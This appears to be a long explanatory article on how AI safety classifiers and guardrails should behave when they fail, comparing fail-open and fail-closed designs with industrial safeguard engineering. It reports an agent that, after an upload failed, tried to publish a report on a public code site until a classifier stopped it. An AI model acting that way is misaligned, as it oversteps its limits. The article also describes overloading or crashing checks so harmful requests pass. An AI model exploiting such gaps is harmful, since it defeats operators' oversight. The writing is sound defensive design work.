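An attacker who can make the check fail can exploit either policy. If the service fails open, they can overload the check to get a harmful request through. If it fails closed, the same overload denies service to other users. Attackers can also deny service while the check is working. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that attackers can exploit safeguards' false positives to block legitimate users' requests.

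The damage also depends on whether the failure is confined to one message.

| Failure | If the service fails open | If the service fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| The check reports that a message is too long or unreadable | That message goes through unscreened | Its sender gets a refusal |
| Heavy use overloads the check | Many users' messages go through unscreened | Many users get refusals |
| The check reads part of a message and returns "allowed" | The unread part goes through | The unread part goes through |

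Failing closed therefore disrupts service much less when a message is too long or unreadable than when the check is overloaded. An operator that fails open in an outage, to keep its assistant available, can still refuse individual messages that the check could not process. Neither policy works well for overload, so it's better to stop one user from affecting the others.

### Making sure the check reads everything

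The simplest way to match the model's input limit to the check's is to lower the model's. If the check can process at most 65,536 tokens, the assistant can refuse anything longer. The cap has to cover everything the model will read, including the conversation so far and any tool results, and it has to sit somewhat below the check's limit because the two models may count tokens differently. The drawback is that people can't submit long documents. Uber's 4,096-token limit is tolerable for customer service but would be far too low for a legal assistant.

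The alternative is to scan long texts in pieces, as Meta recommends for Prompt Guard. The pieces should overlap for the same reason that the chunks of a streamed reply should. With an overlap of 128 tokens, any passage up to that length appears whole in at least one piece. A text of 65,536 tokens needs 128 pieces of 512 tokens without overlap and 171 with it, which is about a third more work.

Scanning in pieces also reduces dilution. Chen and colleagues tried it on six classifiers, using pieces of 64 to 512 words without overlap. They scanned the whole text first, and scanned the pieces only if the first verdict was "safe". At 32,000 words, the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, rose from 40 to 79 out of 100. Scanning the whole text too is sensible because a request spread across a long document may look harmless in every piece.

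Checking text in pieces costs money when a provider charges by length. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, a guide for a widely used AI gateway, explains that Azure counts every 1,000 characters, or part of that, as one billing unit. At the guide's sample price of 0.38 per 1,000 units, presumably in dollars, checking a million characters costs about 38 cents. Scanning the pieces in parallel saves time but puts a sudden load on the check, so splitting text to handle length limits can increase the risk of overload. An operator also needs to cap the number of pieces.

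False alarms are probably the larger problem. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless document split into 171 pieces has a 16% chance of at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because pieces of one document resemble each other. But Kramár and colleagues saw the same effect with a probe that relied on the highest scores anywhere in the prompt. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Cloudflare's surge in false positives fits this pattern. An operator that starts checking more text should expect to raise the threshold for each piece and, if short messages share that threshold, to miss some violations in them.

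Whatever the limit, the software should treat a partly read text as having no verdict:

```
if result.label == "disallowed":
    block()
elif result.label == "allowed" and result.chars_read == len(text_for_model):
    proceed()
else:
    handle_no_verdict()
```

The comparison uses the length of the text that will go to the model, not the length of what the check received, so it also catches cases where something shortened the check's copy on the way. It works only if the check reports how much it read, and it can't detect a difference between two texts of the same length.

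LiteLLM follows this rule for attachments. If a document is over Model Armor's 4 MB limit, or is only a link with no content to scan, the gateway blocks the request by default. Developers can set `fail_on_error: false` to let such files through unscanned. The default will annoy people with large, harmless files, so the refusal should tell them to send a smaller file or paste the relevant part.

### Keeping one user's failures from spreading

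An operator can divide its provider's quota among its users. With a quota of 1,200 checks a minute and a cap of 30 per user, 40 users would have to reach their caps in the same minute to exhaust it. A lower cap is safer but slows down legitimate heavy users, and someone with many accounts can get around any cap. Quotas should count text as well as calls, since a long message takes more processing to check. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) gives the service's limits in both calls and text units per second.

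Reserving capacity helps when all accounts stay within their quotas but their requests need unusually heavy computation. Long texts can go to their own group of servers, so that short messages never wait behind them. The operator has to pay for more hardware, because idle servers in one group can't take work from the other. Giving each account its own circuit breaker keeps one account's errors from switching off everyone's checks, though the operator still needs a shared breaker to react quickly to a real outage.

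The operator can also fail open for most users and switch an account to fail-closed when its checks fail unusually often. If checks fail at random on 1% of requests, an account that sends 200 requests a day should have about two failures a day. Only about four in 100,000 such accounts would have ten or more in a day by chance, so ten is a reasonable threshold for switching.

Real failures are less random than that. Someone who pastes in long contracts all day will have more of them. In an outage, every account would exceed ten failures, and the whole service would switch to failing closed just when its operator had planned for it to stay open. The rule should therefore compare an account's failure rate with the rate at the same time among other accounts that send texts of similar length.

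Tightening an account's policy after a check fails can punish the user for someone else's text. For example, an assistant that summarizes email reads messages from strangers, and one of those messages may cause the failure. In that case, the operator should withhold the message and leave the account's policy unchanged.

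## What does industrial safety engineering say about how a safeguard should fail?

Railway and chemical plant engineers usually try to design systems whose safe condition needs no power or message, so that a fault puts the system in that condition.

### Devices that stop when something breaks

On an old mechanical railway signal, the signaller pulls a wire to show "clear", and a counterweight returns the arm to "danger" if the wire breaks. Train brakes work on the same principle. Compressed air in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so if a hose bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure falls and the brakes go on.

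*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes older train detectors that run a current through the rails. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, which turns the signal red. A dead battery also stops the current, so the signal is red whether there is a train on the track or a fault in the detector.

In a chemical plant, air pressure can hold a shutdown valve open against a spring. Kenexis (2023), a safety consultancy, explains that cutting off the air releases the spring and brings the process to a safe state. Engineers call this design "de-energize to trip", where a trip is the activation of a safeguard. *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, says this design is usually chosen partly because it has fewer dangerous ways to fail. The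 software equivalent is code that proceeds only when it receives an explicit "allowed".

The designer also has to make sure that the system doesn't treat a lost signal as a safe reading. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), guidance from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), describes a sensor whose signal gets stronger as the temperature rises. If the signal disappears, the controller treats the process as cold and heats it further, and the high-temperature alarm doesn't sound. LANL recommends reversing the sensor so that a lost signal is treated as overheating. OpenAI's Guardrails library has a similar problem when it records "not tripped" for a check that could not run.

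### The safe state depends on the process

LANL's example is a valve on a heat exchanger. If the valve supplies steam, it should fail closed, because more steam could overheat the process, but if it supplies refrigerant, it should fail open.

Stopping is the usual safe state for an oil platform, where trouble can spread quickly. But Lundteigen also lists systems that must keep running, including nuclear plants, which need a constant flow of cooling water, and aircraft, which must keep flying until they reach an airport. Some chemical plants must continue until a reaction finishes, because stopping halfway could make it run out of control. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* describes a shop's fire exit that has to both keep outsiders out and let people inside escape.

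Sometimes no state is safe in every situation. An airbag should inflate in a crash, but one that inflates during ordinary driving can make the driver lose control. Lundteigen advises choosing the safe state for the most critical operating mode.

Some safe actions, such as running a cooling pump, need energy that a spring can't supply. For these, engineers add batteries, stored pressure or a second power supply. Kenexis notes that engineers may also prefer a safeguard that needs power to act where unnecessary shutdowns would do harm.

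### Dangerous and safe failures

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safeguards that depend on electronics or software, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. In both standards, a failure is dangerous if it prevents a safeguard from acting and safe if it makes the safeguard act when nothing is wrong. Either kind can be detected, usually by automatic diagnostics, or go undetected.

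The same categories work for a safety check:

| | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | The check times out, the message goes through and an engineer gets an alert | The check crashes, and the error handler returns "allowed" without telling anyone |
| Safe | The check times out, the user gets a refusal and an engineer gets an alert | A faulty check refuses harmless messages, and nobody notices |

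Whether a fault is dangerous depends on the design around it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, points out that a valve that won't close is dangerous if its job is to close and safe if its job is to open. Likewise, a classifier crash is dangerous in a fail-open service and safe in a fail-closed one. Adding an alert means the failure is detected, but it doesn't stop unchecked messages from going through.

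When a plant detects a fault in a safeguard, it can shut down or keep running while staff repair the fault. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, a plant that keeps running needs other measures to replace the safeguard in the meantime.

Dangerous undetected failures are usually the worst, because most industrial safeguards are idle most of the time. A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and if it rusts in place, nobody finds out until an emergency or a test. Plants therefore run regular proof tests, in which they deliberately trigger the safeguard.

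### How the test interval affects risk

The average probability that a safeguard will not work when it is needed is called PFDavg, for "probability of failure on demand". Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ, and staff test the safeguard every T hours and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the probability that the safeguard is broken is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to λT just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

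PFDavg ≈ λT/2

A valve with a failure rate λ of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour fails about once in 57 years. If it is tested once a year (T = 8,760 hours), λT is 0.0175 and PFDavg is about half that, 0.0088, so the valve would fail to close in roughly one emergency in 114. Monthly tests would reduce that to about one in 1,370.

IEC 61508 divides safeguards into four safety integrity levels. Level 1, the weakest, allows a PFDavg from 0.01 up to 0.1, and both limits are ten times lower at each higher level. The valve tested yearly is in level 2.

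A proof test can miss faults. Lundteigen gives the example of a plant that tests its shutdown valves one at a time, which won't reveal that the shared hydraulic supply is too weak to close them all at once. An AI safety check that passes a test during low traffic could similarly fail at peak traffic.

Software also changes much more often than valves. Suppose a bad update or configuration silently disables a safety check once a year on average. With weekly tests, the check would be out of action about 1% of the time, not counting repair time. With hourly tests, the figure would be about 0.006%. By this formula, frequent automatic tests greatly reduce the time a check is out of action, provided they can detect the fault.

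### A second valve and a shared fault

An engineer could install two valves in the same pipe, so that either can stop the flow. If they fail independently, their PFDavg is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 86 times better than one valve. (The divisor is 3 rather than 4 because both valves are likeliest to be broken at the same time, just before a test.)

But the valves may fail together, for example because both have the same badly designed actuator. The usual way to allow for this is to assign a share of each valve's failures, β, to causes that disable both. With β at 5%, the calculation is:

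```
independent faults:  (0.95 × 0.0175)² / 3  ≈ 0.00009
shared faults:        0.05 × 0.0175 / 2    ≈ 0.00044
total                                      ≈ 0.00053
```

Only one fault in 20 is shared, but shared faults cause about 83% of the remaining risk. A third valve of the same type would only reduce the total to about 0.00044.

The real share may be higher. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They suggest a β of 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas and fire detectors and 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in a standard handbook. At 12%, the pair's PFDavg would be about 0.0011, which would move it from level 3 back to level 2. The shares varied widely between installations, so these averages may be wrong for any particular one.

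Lundteigen separates the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is the reason the failure affects more than one device. For example, an incorrect calibration procedure is a root cause, and using it on every sensor is the coupling factor. One remedy is to use different technologies, such as a mechanical relief valve alongside an electronic shutdown system.

### Two checks on one moderation endpoint

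An assistant's input check and output check are roughly like two valves in one pipe, since a harmful exchange often has to get past both. They only partly overlap, because some problems are visible only in the prompt or only in the reply.

Suppose each of the two checks returns no verdict on 0.1% of calls, and the assistant fails open and handles 10 million exchanges a day. If the checks fail independently, about ten exchanges a day get neither check. If they share 5% of their failures, the number is about 510. If both checks call the same moderation endpoint and always fail together, it is 10,000.

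The last figure is an upper limit, because a dropped connection may affect only one of the two calls. But an outage, an expired key or an exhausted quota would disable both, so the second check adds almost no protection against those faults.

Moving the output check to another provider helps only if the two checks don't share another weak point, such as an error handler that returns "allowed" for both. A plain rule in the payment system, such as a cap on refunds, is a better backup because it doesn't depend on a classifier. With a shared endpoint, though, an assistant that fails closed would refuse only 0.1% of exchanges, compared with about 0.2% if the checks failed independently.

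### False alarms and voting

A second valve roughly doubles the rate of unnecessary shutdowns, called spurious trips, because either valve can close by mistake. Ye (2020) notes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate, but that safety engineers often overlook this requirement.

Spurious trips can also make a plant less safe. Ye warns that operators who stop trusting a safeguard may bypass it, and that each restart is another chance for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) note in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* that spurious trips also put stress on equipment. AI operators could adopt the practice of setting two limits, one on unscreened traffic and one on refusals caused by faults, because an operator that sets only the first can meet it by refusing far too many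 requests.

Voting can reduce both kinds of failure. In a two-out-of-three system, three sensors measure the same thing, and the safeguard triggers a shutdown if at least two detect danger. One faulty sensor therefore can't prevent a necessary shutdown or cause an unnecessary one by itself.

For the valve example, with a 5% share of common faults for both kinds of failure, the arrangements compare as follows:

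| Devices needed to trigger a shutdown | PFDavg | Spurious trips, compared with one device |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.0088 | 1 |
| Either of two | 0.00053 | about 2 |
| Both of two | 0.017 | about 0.05 |
| Two of three | 0.00072 | about 0.05 |

Two-out-of-three voting is slightly less reliable at stopping the flow than an either-of-two system, but it has far fewer spurious trips. It would perform even better without shared faults. In an example from PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, it cuts spurious trips from 0.01 to 0.0003 a year and the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) from 0.01 to 0.0004. InstrumentationTools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* calls it the most complex and costly of these arrangements.

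Voting can also correct wrong verdicts from classifiers. In the curated test, Llama Guard missed 15% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless messages. If three classifiers each had these error rates and their errors were independent, a majority vote would miss about 6% of violations and wrongly block about 2% of harmless messages.

If two of three classifiers must object to block a message and one times out, the software can count the missing vote as "block" or "allow". If it counts as "block", one more objection is enough to block the message, and the remaining two classifiers together miss about 2% of violations but wrongly block 17% of harmless messages. If it counts as "allow", both must object, so they miss 28% of violations and wrongly block less than 1% of harmless messages. Lundteigen lists the stricter rule, switching from two-out-of-three to either-of-two after a fault,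 among the measures for fail-safe design. Both rules are less extreme than allowing or blocking every message.

These figures are optimistic, because classifiers trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that safety classifiers tend to miss more in long texts, so several classifiers voting together could easily fail on the same long document. Three classifiers also need about three times as much computation as one.

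### Fail-safe defaults in computer security

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder brought a similar idea into computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should deny access unless a rule grants it.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" argues that a bug in a system that requires permission will tend to refuse somebody who should have access, and that person will complain, whereas a bug in a system that looks for reasons to refuse will tend to let people in, and nobody may notice. In the terms of IEC 61508, requiring permission turns dangerous undetected failures into safe detected ones.

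Most safety classifiers look for reasons to refuse. That is hard to avoid in a chat, but an agent's operator can instead list what the agent may do, such as refunding up to $50 to the customer's original card, and have the software reject everything else.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "least common mechanism", is to minimize the machinery that all users depend on, which is also a reason to avoid a single shared endpoint. They count denying service to authorized users as one of three kinds of security violation. They also describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so quoting "fail-safe defaults" doesn't settle whether an AI service should fail closed.

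### Refusal is not always a safe state

For an ordinary chat reply, refusing works much like closing a valve. The user is annoyed and can try again later.

An agent in the middle of a task is more like the chemical plant that has to finish its reaction. Suppose an agent has canceled a customer's flight, and the check on its tool calls fails before it can book the replacement. Stopping would have been safe before the cancellation, but now it would leave the customer without a seat. It would be better to restore the old booking or hand the case to a person, so the operator needs to choose a safe state for each stage of the task.

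Refusal can also be dangerous for someone who tells an assistant they are thinking of suicide. A better response is a message that people have written and approved in advance, with the number of a crisis line. Like the cooling pump, this safeguard has to work during a failure, so the software must be able to send the message without the failed check or the model.

### How far the calculations apply

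PFDavg is meant for safeguards needed at most once a year, but a busy assistant may receive harmful requests every minute. For frequent demands, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen explains that engineers can then leave a detected fault out of the calculation only if the safeguard moves to its safe state, because the next demand may come before anyone has repaired the fault. If one in 10,000 of the assistant's 10 million daily requests is harmful, a fail-open check that is down for an hour lets about 42 harmful requests through unscreened, even if an engineer got an alert in the first second.

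The formulas also assume that the failure rate λ is constant and that emergencies don't cause the safeguard to fail. These assumptions are reasonable for a rusting valve and a pressure surge unrelated to the rust, but they are wrong when an attacker has discovered that a certain kind of file crashes the check.

Safety engineers call faults of this kind systematic failures, meaning failures that come from an existing mistake and recur whenever the same conditions do. Lundteigen expects them to be the largest contributor to failures in practice and includes them in failure rates, because imperfect repairs make them recur somewhat randomly. An attacker who knows the trigger removes that randomness by causing the failure deliberately. The operator has to fix the fault or restrict the input that causes it, since a second copy of the same check would crash on the same file.

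A classifier's wrong answers are an even larger problem for the comparison, because each missed violation is in effect a dangerous undetected failure. Llama Guard's 15% miss rate exceeds the 0.1 limit for level 1, even before counting outages. The comparison is rough, because test prompts are not a random sample of real attacks and a PFDavg for equipment doesn't normally measure this kind of error. Still, it suggests that an operator shouldn't treat a single classifier as equivalent to an industrial shutdown system, even if the classifier never crashes.

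Standards bodies have begun to address this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Conventional safety functions, of which a refund cap is a simple example, are much closer to what IEC 61508 was written for. A follow-on series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, according to BSI, the British standards body. The part containing example applications was still a draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it. Because this work focuses on equipment, it is more useful for agents that operate machinery than for chatbots that only write text.

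## What can an assistant still do while its safety checks are down?

An operator can choose a different degraded mode for each of an assistant's tasks. The table lists the main modes, starting with those that keep the most of the service running.

| Mode | What keeps running | What must be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Last known good rules (fail stale) | Everything | A stored copy of the previous rules or model, with a limit on its age |
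| Smaller local classifier | Everything, with weaker screening | A tested model on the operator's own servers |
| Less capable model | Most topics, with weaker answers | Enough capacity on the second model for all traffic |
| Fewer topics or tools | A list of low-risk tasks | The list, and software outside the model that enforces it |
| Read-only action | Looking things up and drafting | Credentials that can't change anything |
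| Human approval | As much as people have time to review | Trained reviewers, and a rule for when they fall behind |
| Queue | Accepting requests without carrying them out | Durable storage and expiry times |
| Refusal with an explanation | A fixed message | Approved wording, and contacts that work during the failure |

### Last known good rules

In 2026, Cloudflare finished the repairs it had promised after its two outages. Its software now keeps using the last known good configuration where it can. Where it can't, engineers have decided case by case whether it should fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. If the bot classifier receives a data file it can't read, it should reject the file and keep the old one. If there is no old file, it fails open, which Cloudflare calls "a much better outcome than downtime".

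A program can fail stale only if it loads and tests the new file before discarding the old one. This protects against bad data and bad releases, including a faulty new version of a classifier. It doesn't help when the classifier's server is overloaded or unreachable, and customers of a third-party moderation endpoint usually have no old copy to run.

An operator that falls back to the last good copy of its settings loses any protection added since that copy was made. The loss is usually small, but operators make some changes urgently because an attack is under way. One such change set off Cloudflare's second outage. Keeping the previous settings would have kept the websites up, but without the protection the change was meant to add.

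Outdated permissions can be more dangerous than outdated filters. If a company dismisses an employee at noon but its assistant is still using the morning's access list, the former employee can get in. An operator might let the assistant use an old list of insults for up to a week, but an old list of permissions for only ten minutes, before switching to a stricter mode.

### A smaller classifier can be better or worse than none

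If the main classifier returns no verdict, the software can send the text to a second one. A very small model such as Semalith can run on the assistant's own servers, so it doesn't depend on the network connection or provider that failed.

Claude Code has a second classifier, but it isn't small or local. When Anthropic's server doesn't review a session at all, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests, by default to Claude Sonnet 5. This happens most often because a company's proxy strips out the request for review or the cloud platform doesn't support it yet. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Anthropic substitutes the model the session is already using, or an Opus model if the session runs on Fable. A timeout on a single action doesn't trigger the switch.

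The value of a weak fallback depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and its main classifier is down for an hour. The fallback misses 40% of harmful requests and blocks 10% of harmless ones.

| Policy during the hour | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 42 | 0 |
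| Weak fallback | 17 | about 42,000 |
| Fail closed | 0 | about 417,000 |

The fallback is safer than failing open and much less disruptive than failing closed. Letting 17 harmful requests through is probably acceptable if they are for insults, but probably not if they are for weapon designs.

A weak fallback can also take the place of a person who would have done better. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes software that sorts patients' written messages at Rwandan health centers into critical, urgent and routine. An early build used keyword matching when no model was available. In a test, the matcher caught a small minority of critical cases and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. Bayizere removed it because "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged".

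The evidence for this is thin. Bayizere gives no exact rates, because the script that calculated them was never saved with the project, and the system has not been used with patients. But the reasoning holds whenever staff would otherwise read the messages themselves. Currently, if the model fails, the software returns an error with an instruction to sort patients by hand. It records nothing, so the patient is not in any queue until someone acts on the error.

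The current design also supports a list of warning terms that can raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. The database rejects any record that breaks this rule. The list is still empty because no clinician has validated a list of terms.

An AI operator could restrict its own fallback in the same way. During an outage, a keyword list could block messages but never approve them, and any message it didn't block would still go to a person or into a queue. The list would wrongly block some harmless messages, but it couldn't let through anything that would otherwise have been stopped.

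### A less capable model

An operator can also switch to a model with less knowledge to reduce the harm an unscreened answer could do. This makes most sense when the main worry is expert help with something dangerous, such as a biological weapon.

Anthropic already switches models when its safeguards block a request. According to Anthropic, a blocked request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 may go to Opus 5 if it concerns biology, chemistry or the life sciences, and to Opus 4.8 if it concerns offensive cybersecurity techniques. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model wrote the reply. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Blocked requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 may also go to a less capable model. Switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but API developers have to set it up, and some blocked requests don't go to another model.

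In these cases the check has worked and returned a "block" verdict. Using the same method in an outage would be harder because every conversation would switch to the second model, not just flagged requests, so that model would need capacity for the full traffic. If both models depended on the same failed classifier, the second model's replies would also go unscreened. Older models may also be easier to persuade to break their rules.

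A less capable model is a poor fallback for an agent with access to payments. It can issue a wrong refund as easily as a better model can, and it may follow hidden instructions in a web page more often.

### Fewer tools

For agents, limiting what the software can do is usually more effective. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies this to robots controlled by language models. An authorized person signs a mission that lists the permitted objects, places and tools, and a gate compares every proposed action with that mission. If the signature is invalid, a field is missing or the gate's own code raises an error, the robot doesn't carry out the action.

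A robot that can't act may be dangerous, for example if its arm is pressing on someone. The design therefore authorizes a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for human help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each action. That policy has to run outside the failed gate, and the design lists an emergency controller among its trusted components.

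Emergency actions can also be misused. In an early test, the gate let a robot return to base because the mission didn't specify a low battery as a condition. The gate rejected the same action after Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition. Without such conditions, someone could stop deliveries by showing the robot a false warning.

Chepuri and Srivastava warn against letting the robot's controller carry out the model's raw commands when the gate crashes. They recommend routing every motor command through the gate so that none can bypass it. Their prototype rejected all 109 unauthorized actions that two language models proposed in tests. But those tests covered attacks on a working gate, and the prototype has not run on a robot or in a full simulator, so the emergency set remains a design.

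A software agent needs a similar set of actions. For the shop's assistant, these might include freezing a payment in progress, restoring a canceled order and alerting staff.

### Reading without acting

When Claude Code's classifier is down, the agent can still read files and make most edits in the project folder, because those actions don't need a review. If retries keep failing, Anthropic advises users to continue with read-only tasks and come back to the blocked action later.

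Users can also choose a stricter mode. In plan mode, the agent researches a task and proposes changes without editing the source code. But by default the classifier also reviews shell commands in plan mode, so a user may have to turn that setting off and approve the commands personally. The `dontAsk` mode allows reads and actions the user has approved in advance, and denies anything that would normally need a prompt. It is useful in an outage only if the user has already listed the approved commands.

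A read-only agent that can fetch web pages can still leak a customer's data by including it in the address it requests. A read-only mode should therefore restrict web access as well as changes to files. Even with both restrictions, the assistant can write harmful text in its replies.

Claude Code accepts a related risk when it delivers a subagent's unreviewed report to another model with a warning note, because that model may ignore the note.

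### People miss most dangerous commands

Human approval seems like a natural replacement for a classifier. In Claude Code, a user can leave auto mode during an outage and approve each action by hand. Claude Code also turns to human approval when the classifier repeatedly blocks actions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In an automated run there may be nobody to approve the action, so it doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

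The evidence for human approval is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same ones. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier missed.

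Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was promoting auto mode. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so real developers may be more careful. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests they don't read them closely either.

If these rates held in an outage, a developer who switched from the classifier to manual approval would let through about eight times as many dangerous commands. That supports Claude Code's choice to deny most actions that get no verdict instead of asking the user about each one.

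Asking users for approval less often may help them catch more dangerous actions. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plan rejections are probably about the approach, not safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan. In an outage, an operator could ask the user to approve one short, specific plan and have the software reject anything outside it.

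### When everyone needs a person at once

A developer who approves commands on their own computer may get tired, and a central team that reviews requests for a whole service can also run out of time. Suppose a shop's assistant handles 1,000 refunds an hour and normally refers 50 of them to five employees, who together can review 150 an hour. If the safety check fails and every refund needs human review, 850 will still be waiting after an hour.

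Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion in some cases.

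Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator more detail. The cars had few problems in the first hours, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

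In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). If each of the 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment, there would have been about 12 requests per worker, even with none from other cities.

Waiting was unsafe for cars stopped in the middle of traffic. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked it. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The hotline for reporting stuck cars was therefore failing at the same time as the system for freeing them.

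Waymo's account supports the claim that human fallback becomes overloaded when many people or machines need it at once, but it doesn't show how much of the disruption this overload caused. Waymo says ordinary traffic or other drivers caused some of the 1,593 stops, and the city says it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The human help was also for uncertain situations and did not replace a failed safety check. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

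Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. An AI operator can copy the alerts easily. Reducing the number of requests is riskier because some actions will then go ahead without review. The operator should decide in advance which actions can.

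### Holding requests until the check returns

Queuing an action preserves the safety check because the action doesn't run until there is a verdict. This suits refunds, account changes and other tasks that can wait an hour. It doesn't suit a live conversation, although a pause of a few seconds may be acceptable. When Claude Code has no verdict on an action, it sometimes waits before denying it so that the agent doesn't retry immediately, and shows the user a countdown.

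If the check has little spare capacity, the queue that builds up during an outage takes longer to clear than the outage lasted. If the shop receives 1,000 refund requests an hour and its classifier can check 1,250, a one-hour outage leaves 1,000 waiting. New requests keep arriving, so the classifier clears only 250 of the backlog each hour and needs four hours to catch up.

While a request waits, the customer may have called and received the refund already, so the software has to check the order again before it pays. It also has to avoid paying twice if the connection breaks during release. Claude Code doesn't resend a request whose response failed after a tool call had begun, because resending could run the same call twice. The shop could give each refund a unique number and have the payment system reject duplicates.

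The operator also has to decide which requests come first. Bayizere places messages the model declined to classify, or classified with low confidence, behind critical cases but ahead of urgent and routine ones. An unclassified message might come from a patient in danger, so a missing verdict shouldn't count as evidence of low priority.

### Refusal with an explanation

If none of these modes is safe enough, the assistant should refuse and explain what to do next. It should tell the user that the service has a fault, that nobody has judged the request harmful, and whether trying again is likely to help. Some Claude Code denials include this last detail.

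The explanation matters for agents too, because an agent may respond to a failure by trying another way to do the task. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. When an action is refused because the classifier is down, the software has to block such workarounds by default, and the message should tell the agent to wait or do other work.

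For urgent problems, the refusal needs to include a contact that doesn't depend on the failed service or on the people handling the outage. Waymo's hotline didn't meet this requirement. In KinyaMed, every message to a patient ends with instructions for getting more urgent help, whatever urgency the software assigns, so that nobody takes "routine" to mean it is safe to stay at home.

### Testing modes that are rarely used

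A fallback can break without anyone noticing because it sits idle during normal operation. Bayizere found that a classifier copied without its tokenizer, the component that converts text into units the model can read, loaded without an error. It treated every word as unknown but returned normal-looking probabilities. A standby classifier with this fault would appear healthy until the operator needed it.

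To try to deal with this, Cloudflare created backup ways for staff to log in to 18 important internal services during an outage, and more than 200 people practiced emergency procedures on April 7, 2026. The drill tests whether engineers can get in to make repairs, but not whether every product will fall back on its old configuration as planned.

An operator can test an automatic fallback more often by sending it a copy of 1% of normal traffic and comparing its verdicts with those of the main check. This would reveal a missing tokenizer within minutes, but not a lack of capacity. To test capacity, the operator also needs to replay a busy hour's traffic through the fallback at full speed, with payment tools and other real actions disconnected.

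## Should an assistant stop when its audit log stops?

An assistant whose audit log has failed can still block harmful requests, because its safety checks are still running. The failure causes no immediate harm, but the missing records matter later, when a customer denies having asked for a refund to a new card, or when staff want to know whether one account tried the same forbidden question in 50 different wordings.

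Delay does much less harm to logging than to filtering. A filter's verdict is almost worthless an hour after the reply has gone out, but a log record that arrives an hour late can still be used to settle a dispute. An operator whose log server is down can therefore often keep the assistant running and send the records later.

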